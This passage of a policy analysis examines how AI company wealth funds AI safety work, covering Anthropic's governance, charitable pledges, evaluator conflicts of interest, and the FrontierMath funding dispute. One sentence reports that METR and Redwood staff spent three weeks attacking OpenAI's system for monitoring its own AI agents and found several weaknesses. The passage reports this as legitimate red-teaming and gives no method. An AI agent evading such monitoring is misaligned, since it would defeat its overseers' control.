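The trust's powers are weaker against the founders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to release a dangerous model, the founders and employees could unite against the trust and neutralise it. The employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so a delay that lowered the price would cost them heavily. OpenAI's staff had a similar interest in 2023 and sided with Altman. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that the trust and the founders agreed on the long delay to Anthropic's Mythos model, when they felt ahead of their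 rivals. Nobody has yet seen what the trust would do in a disagreement.

The trust also does not have to put AI safety first. Anthropic wants trustees with experience in national security, public policy and social enterprise as well as safety, and Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not a safety body. This will matter more when most of the founders have left and their special share expires. The trust will then be the main centre of control, and the board will be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Staggered terms would slow a takeover, but they would also slow the removal of careless directors.

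Amazon and Google can't elect a director at Anthropic, but their contracts still give them influence, because Anthropic would struggle to train a model without their computing power or to replace the sales they bring in. The early safety-minded investors have no such contracts, and any votes they hold count for little beside the founders' 50.1%, so the main benefit of their shares is now financial.

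### Five ways to book an investment

An imaginary example shows how much the booking rule matters. In 2021 a donor buys $10 million of new shares in an AI company that spends a fifth of its money on safety work. In 2026 the donor sells the shares to a pension fund for $100 million and gives all the proceeds to dedicated safety organisations. A critic estimates that the original investment did $5 million worth of harm by speeding up capabilities.

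| Rule for the investment, $ million | Entry for 2021 | Entry for 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it in full | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Count only the safety share | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| Don't count it, or anything that comes from it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count it as a harm | −5 | 100 | 95 |
| Count only what the donor gives away | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the full investment to the gift counts $10 million twice, because the donor got that $10 million back when the pension fund bought the shares, and it is part of the $100 million given away. If the shares had not risen at all, the donor would have invested $10 million, sold the shares for $10 million and given that away, and the total would be recorded as $20 million. The AI company would still have spent the original $10 million, but the pension fund would have taken over that investment, so the donor would have given up only $10 million.

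Counting investments in full also gives implausible totals for real companies. FTX's $500 million would have been more than six times the roughly $80 million that the three main grantmakers gave to AI safety in 2023. Amazon's and Google's $41 billion would be 22 times the total that Manifund expects from its 13 funders in 2026. Excluding Amazon and Google because they didn't invest for the sake of safety would make the total depend on investors' motives, and FTX's are unclear.

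Counting only the safety share is more reasonable, but it requires knowing how the company divided its spending, and when. Anthropic still held $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026, most of the money it had ever raised, so counting a share of each investment in the year it arrived would include safety research that nobody had done yet. A tally that also lists the imaginary company's own safety spending would count the $2 million twice, raising the total to $104 million.

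The strictest rule excludes the gift as well, on the grounds that money made from an AI company isn't independent of it. That avoids double counting but would also leave out $100 million of work by dedicated safety organisations. Whether such gifts compromise their recipients is a separate question that applies equally to donations from Anthropic's founders and employees.

People who think Anthropic should never have existed would count the early investments in it as a harm. The capabilities offset can reflect this in principle, but its size would vary by investor and would not appear in any accounts. It would be near zero for an investor whose money merely replaced a venture capitalist's, but might be large for one whose name persuaded good engineers to join.

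The most practical rule is to count only what the donor gives away, and to count it when it reaches an organisation doing safety work. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake shows why the date matters. A careless tally could include their share of the $124 million round in 2021, the transfer of about $500 million worth of shares to a nonprofit in 2025, and each grant the nonprofit later makes from the proceeds. Under this rule, only the grants to organisations doing safety work would count. The transfer committed the shares to charity in general, and the largest part of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health.

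Under this rule, the annual total would exclude investments, but they would still be worth recording on a separate list, with the date, the amount, whether the shares were new, what votes came with them and the investor's stated reason for buying them. Open Philanthropy's $30 million to OpenAI also belongs on that list. It was a gift, so it has no returns that could be donated later, but its main purpose was to gain influence over how OpenAI was run, through a board seat that Karnofsky gave up in 2021.

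## Safety organisations paid for with AI company wealth

Jaan Tallinn has for years had a fortune in AI shares and a wish to give some of it away, and thousands of AI company employees will soon be in the same position. By the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, the company, its founders and its employees had promised shares worth about $250 billion to charitable and public purposes. Hardly any of that has reached a charity, and nobody has set aside a fixed part for AI safety, but a small fraction would be enough to change who funds the field.

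### Pledged, available and given

Anthropic's seven founders have made the largest pledge, to give away 80% of their equity. At the listing price of $83 a share, the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The title quotes the company's investor filing, which shows that the pledges aren't legally binding. The founders haven't decided when they will give the money, how much they will give or who will receive it.

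The value of the pledges depends on what investors think Anthropic is worth. In March 2026, when they valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion. By late October the pledges were worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price, Sataua (2026) reported in Fortune, although the founders had promised the same 80% throughout.

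About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating their shares. TechCrunch, which Canelakes cites, estimates that employees have pledged about $20 billion at the listing price and that Anthropic would add $46 billion. The company gives three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. If these totals are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate.

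This match makes the gifts hard to classify. If a longer-serving employee pledges shares worth $1 million, the company adds $3 million. Classified by payer, $1 million would count as an individual's gift and $3 million as money from a frontier AI company, even if the employee chose who received all of it.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the first addition could come at $124.50 a share. With that addition, the fund would be worth about $148 billion, more than double its value at the listing price.

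Anthropic's public benefit fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and its announced purposes have little to do with AI safety. Anthropic mentions donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic says it keeps safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. This concedes part of the counterfactual argument, since a company would pay for some commercially valuable research anyway. Anthropic has promised more detail on the fund's governance in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

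The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit parent, owned 26% of the company in January 2026, which gave it assets of about $130 billion on paper, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Most large American foundations must pay out 5% of their assets each year, which would be about $6.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is legally a public charity and has no minimum. Its first large round of grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits working on subjects such as civic engagement and job training.

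The foundation has also promised $25 billion, without a timetable, for health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The AI resilience grants it was finalising in June would be roughly an eighth of that $1 billion.

| Source | Promised or held | When it can move | Part reserved for AI safety |
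|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | None announced |
| Anthropic's employees | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each employee decides |
| Anthropic's match for employees | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts | None announced |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | None announced |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion in January 2026 | No minimum payout | An unstated part of the $25 billion |

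The Anthropic figures in the table use the listing price. The dates come from lockup rules, which stop insiders from selling straight after a listing. The lockups could end a little earlier, after certain quarterly results. Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, and employees could sell a small part of their holdings at the listing.

An employee who has given shares away may not yet have funded anything. Many of these gifts go first into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, so the money can stay there for years. Someone adding up these gifts carelessly could count the same $1 million four times, as an employee's pledge, a deposit in the account, a contribution to one of Coefficient Giving's funds and a grant to a safety group.

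Anthropic's own commitments are far smaller than the pledges but more definite. The company has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $200 million to a partnership with the Gates Foundation, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Recipients of the first $500,000 of the Bay Area money included a food bank and a firefighters' toy programme.

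Of these five larger commitments, which total $640 million, the closest to AI safety is the $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action in 2026. The group campaigns for AI safeguards and backs candidates who support regulation. Canelakes calls the gift policy spending rather than charity, and even people who count policy research as AI safety work might leave out support for election candidates.

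People who study philanthropy doubt that all of the promised money will be donated. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash, whose company Daffy runs donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, expects this younger generation to give faster, though his business benefits if they do. Much of the money may also go to causes other than AI safety. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are preparing for it, and in July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion.

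The most widely quoted forecast is by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. She estimated that spending 10% of it a year would add $37 billion to annual giving. If 5% of that increase went to AI safety, it would match the $1.85 billion that all 13 of Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026.

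### Evaluators and their donors

Some of the people deciding where to donate built the systems that safety organisations examine. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims and says that reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has also written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Transformer quotes both statements. They are hard to reconcile unless the reviewers turn down those donations.

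An evaluator with a budget of $20 million, $12 million of it from Anthropic's staff, might find a serious flaw in a new Claude model a week before release. Even if nobody at Anthropic called, the evaluator's director would know that the donors believe in the company, that some of them built the model and that the finding could lower the value of their shares. The director might still publish the finding, but with a milder title, and choose a less awkward subject the following year.

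One critic compares this with a drug company paying for the institute that tests its drugs, which is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute becomes less able to report a drug that fails. The critic also accepts that Anthropic's thousands of employees don't all agree, and that some may pay for work that criticises the company. Another objection the critic accepts is that governments and older foundations are spending more on AI safety, which would dilute any one company's influence.

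The critic suggests checking again in about five years. The worry would be confirmed if wealth from Anthropic supplied more than 40% of safety nonprofits' money and groups that called for binding limits on AI grew more slowly than the rest. It would be evidence against the worry if the field got most of its money from outside the industry. These tests are sensible, although a group that wants binding limits could also grow slowly because it is badly run.

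There is little evidence yet on whether funding from AI company staff affects what safety evaluators publish, because most of the money hasn't arrived. The evaluators with the best record of criticising companies have other sources of funding. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. Redwood relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune. The report shows that philanthropy can pay for tough evaluations, but not what evaluators would publish if the companies' own staff were paying.

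### When share prices fall

The second concern is that the budget for outside scrutiny will depend on the companies' share prices. TNW calls such scrutiny a "derivative" of AI valuations, after the financial contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. An expected gift of 100,000 shares to a safety group would have fallen in value from about $9.7 million to $8.8 million. TechCrunch's estimate for the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell by $12 billion over the same days.

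TNW argues that a crash would cut the budget for auditing AI just when the case for auditing grew stronger. Whether this is true depends on the cause of the crash. If prices fell because a model had caused a disaster, regulators would need independent investigators immediately, but the investigators' donors would have just lost much of their money. If prices fell because AI had stopped improving, there would be less to investigate. Tallinn's argument for owning AI shares relies on the second kind of crash, since his giving is then largest when AI is advancing quickly. Prices could also fall in a financial crisis that had little to do with AI, which would reduce funding while the models stayed as capable as before.

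Safety organisations suddenly lost a large donor in 2022, when the FTX exchange, which had a charitable arm called the Future Fund, collapsed. Nonprofits lost grants they had counted on, and some had to return money. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, told Transformer that a fall in Anthropic's shares would be less damaging, because nobody could reclaim gifts that employees had made from honestly earned equity. Organisations could still lose donations they expected in later years.

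Donors can reduce the risk that their funding will fall with an AI company's value by selling shares and holding a wider range of investments. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, wants the OpenAI Foundation to do this. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, has defended the foundation's financial link to the company, arguing that the more the company succeeds, the more money the foundation will have for giving. That is true when the company does well, but years when it does badly matter at least as much to a nonprofit that has to pay salaries every month.

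### Groups that want to halt AI

A donor with $10 million in Anthropic shares who funded a campaign to stop Anthropic's work would be paying to reduce their own wealth. Transformer therefore thought it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI would receive little of the money from Anthropic's stock. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said that Coefficient Giving refused to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

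In an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, responded to the general suspicion about such funding by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He added that he had no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give, because they are many separate people. In October 2025, Coefficient had already acknowledged that it supplied a concentrated share of the field's money and had asked other funders to correct its "blind spots".

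The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and its president, Nate Soares, signed a statement accusing Anthropic of misleading the public. MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser raised $3.4 million towards a goal of $6 million, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). That total included $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million.

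Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, so people with a stake in the company do sometimes pay for campaigns to halt its work. Moskovitz's gift alone was nearly three times as large as the whole fundraiser. But Elmore's complaint is about PauseAI US, so the gift doesn't resolve it. MIRI also does research and has worked in the field for decades, while PauseAI organises ordinary people and protests, so a funder could support MIRI and still avoid PauseAI.

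Funders may also disagree with Elmore about strategy. Karnofsky, for example, favours helping companies reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. He works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders, so critics see the argument as self-serving. But he could hold the same view without owning a share, and nobody can tell from a list of grants which reason decided a rejection.

### What safety organisations accept

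METR has the strictest known rule among the main evaluators on money from AI companies and their staff, and the rule has become stricter. In an undated appeal for donations, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. By March 2026 METR was refusing money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and it told Transformer that it was stricter still in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies.

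Despite the rule, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly twice the size of Redwood's grant from Coefficient Giving. Refusing money addresses only one of the four channels of influence, however. METR still relies on the companies for free access to their models. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that critics also point to the former AI company staff among its employees, including Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

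Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and tests models, accepts money from AI companies. Since 2024 it has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence and whether the results will be public, though it makes exceptions for some sensitive work for governments. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would, so that its donors don't subsidise a company's research.

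Epoch AI publishes the amount of almost every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026, and accounts for roughly 96% of the listed total. For company projects, Epoch names the client and the work but doesn't publish the price, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its income comes from the companies it tests.

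Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, arguing that they will do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. The conflict of interest is probably small because the stocks are part of a diversified portfolio. Even so, Epoch's forecasts of AI progress would be more convincing if it didn't profit when investors believed them.

The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy in March 2026 on donations from AI company employees. That doesn't mean they took such money. FAR.AI tests models for developers, so a gift from a developer's staff would raise questions about its independence. MIRI has less need for a policy because it publishes arguments about AI and doesn't inspect particular models. METR changed its rule within months of Transformer's survey, so the other organisations may have changed theirs too.

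The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts neither company money nor personal gifts from frontier companies' employees, although Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, posts its conflict-of-interest policy and an itemised list of donations. MATS's *Financial Transparency* includes free use of OpenAI's products, which MATS values at $120,000. That is less than 1% of the $15.5 million MATS received from Coefficient Giving in two 2025 donations, but most tallies of company support leave out free products.

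### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-documented case of undisclosed company funding involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring the abilities of AI models. Epoch AI commissioned the problems from more than 60 mathematicians and announced the set in November 2024. It kept the problems unpublished so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers. The contributors signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules, such as not discussing the problems by email.

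On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3 that scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath benchmark. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. An Epoch contractor then complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that many of the mathematicians hadn't known.

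Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the time of o3's launch. He called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* added that the contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but that Epoch hadn't done so consistently. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why the public wasn't told, but Epoch was responsible for much of the failure to inform the mathematicians.

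The arrangement may have made o3's score less credible. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. That set of problems was still unfinished, although Besiroglu's reply had described it as an existing safeguard.

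Another concern was that the benchmark could help OpenAI build more capable models. Even without training on a good test, a company that owns one can run it on dozens of small experimental models and keep whichever methods score best. Some contributors probably thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous systems, and critics on the forum called the arrangement a betrayal of trust. One defender replied that the public gained more from knowing how capable models were than it lost from slightly faster progress, but agreed that Epoch had been wrong to keep the funding quiet.

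Nobody in the dispute showed that OpenAI's money had changed a result that Epoch published. One forum user guessed that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, less than half of the $4.1 million that Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) had given Epoch that April. Although the contract was fairly small, its terms kept Epoch, an independent organisation, from disclosing its funder.

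Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also set aside 50 of the 300 problems that OpenAI had commissioned and withheld their solutions from the company. Epoch now lists its projects for OpenAI, which in 2026 included an audit of the FrontierMath data. Other funders have supported some later work on the benchmark, including Schmidt Sciences, which paid for a pilot set of unsolved problems. Epoch still takes OpenAI's money, so its reform depends on negotiating contracts that allow these disclosures.

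### Which safeguards work

Refusing this money is the most convincing safeguard for organisations that judge particular companies, because readers don't have to guess how the money affected the findings. It will mean giving up more funding as more of the world's philanthropic money comes from AI shares. METR competes with AI companies for staff, as Barnes pointed out, so it has to pay high salaries while turning away the donors whose wealth is growing fastest. If every safety organisation adopted the same rule, many would have to shrink or depend even more on Coefficient Giving.

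The wording of a rule also affects which gifts it covers. METR's rule covers gifts that an employee makes or directs. Suppose an Anthropic engineer puts $1 million into a fund run by an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy, and Longview's managers decide to support METR. The engineer hasn't directed the gift, so it may fall outside the rule, even though the money came from Anthropic shares. METR lists pooled funds from Longview among its supporters, but this doesn't show that any of their money came from AI company staff.

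Coefficient Giving now runs pooled funds for particular causes and invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to join them. Like a common fund that companies pay into, a pool protects an evaluator from the influence of a single donor, but not from a group of donors who work at the same company. Fund managers could publish the share of money that comes from each company's staff, which would also let groups with funding rules like METR's decide whether to accept a grant.

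Disclosure takes little effort, so groups that can't afford to refuse money should at least disclose who funds them. The FrontierMath case shows that disclosure has to come before the work starts and that the sponsor must not be able to veto it. However, readers who learn of a conflict of interest may distrust good research along with bad.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally separate from the company, but the separation achieves little because the same people run both. In January 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors were also directors of the company. By contrast, when California's nonprofit health insurers became businesses in the 1990s, state regulators required independent foundations to take over their charitable assets. OpenAI has also subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including members of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. One coalition member,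 PICO California, accepted $450,000 from the foundation with no unusual restrictions on its advocacy and said it would keep campaigning. That is mildly reassuring, but the foundation's choice of recipients would be a better test if independent directors made it.

Public money comes from outside the industry and doesn't fall automatically when AI shares do. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, which also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. Berger argues that philanthropy has to fund much of the safety work for now because government institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and that people trained at places like Redwood could later work for regulators.

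Governments also have interests. NPR reported that in February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. While an evaluator funded by Anthropic employees' donations would have had a reason to judge Claude leniently that month, one funded by the federal government would have had a reason to judge it harshly.

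An organisation can also protect itself by holding enough cash to keep operating if it loses a donor. MIRI's December fundraiser and the gifts that followed in early 2026 roughly tripled its reserves. An evaluator with three years of spending in reserve could keep paying its staff while it looked for new funders if a finding angered its largest donor or AI shares crashed.
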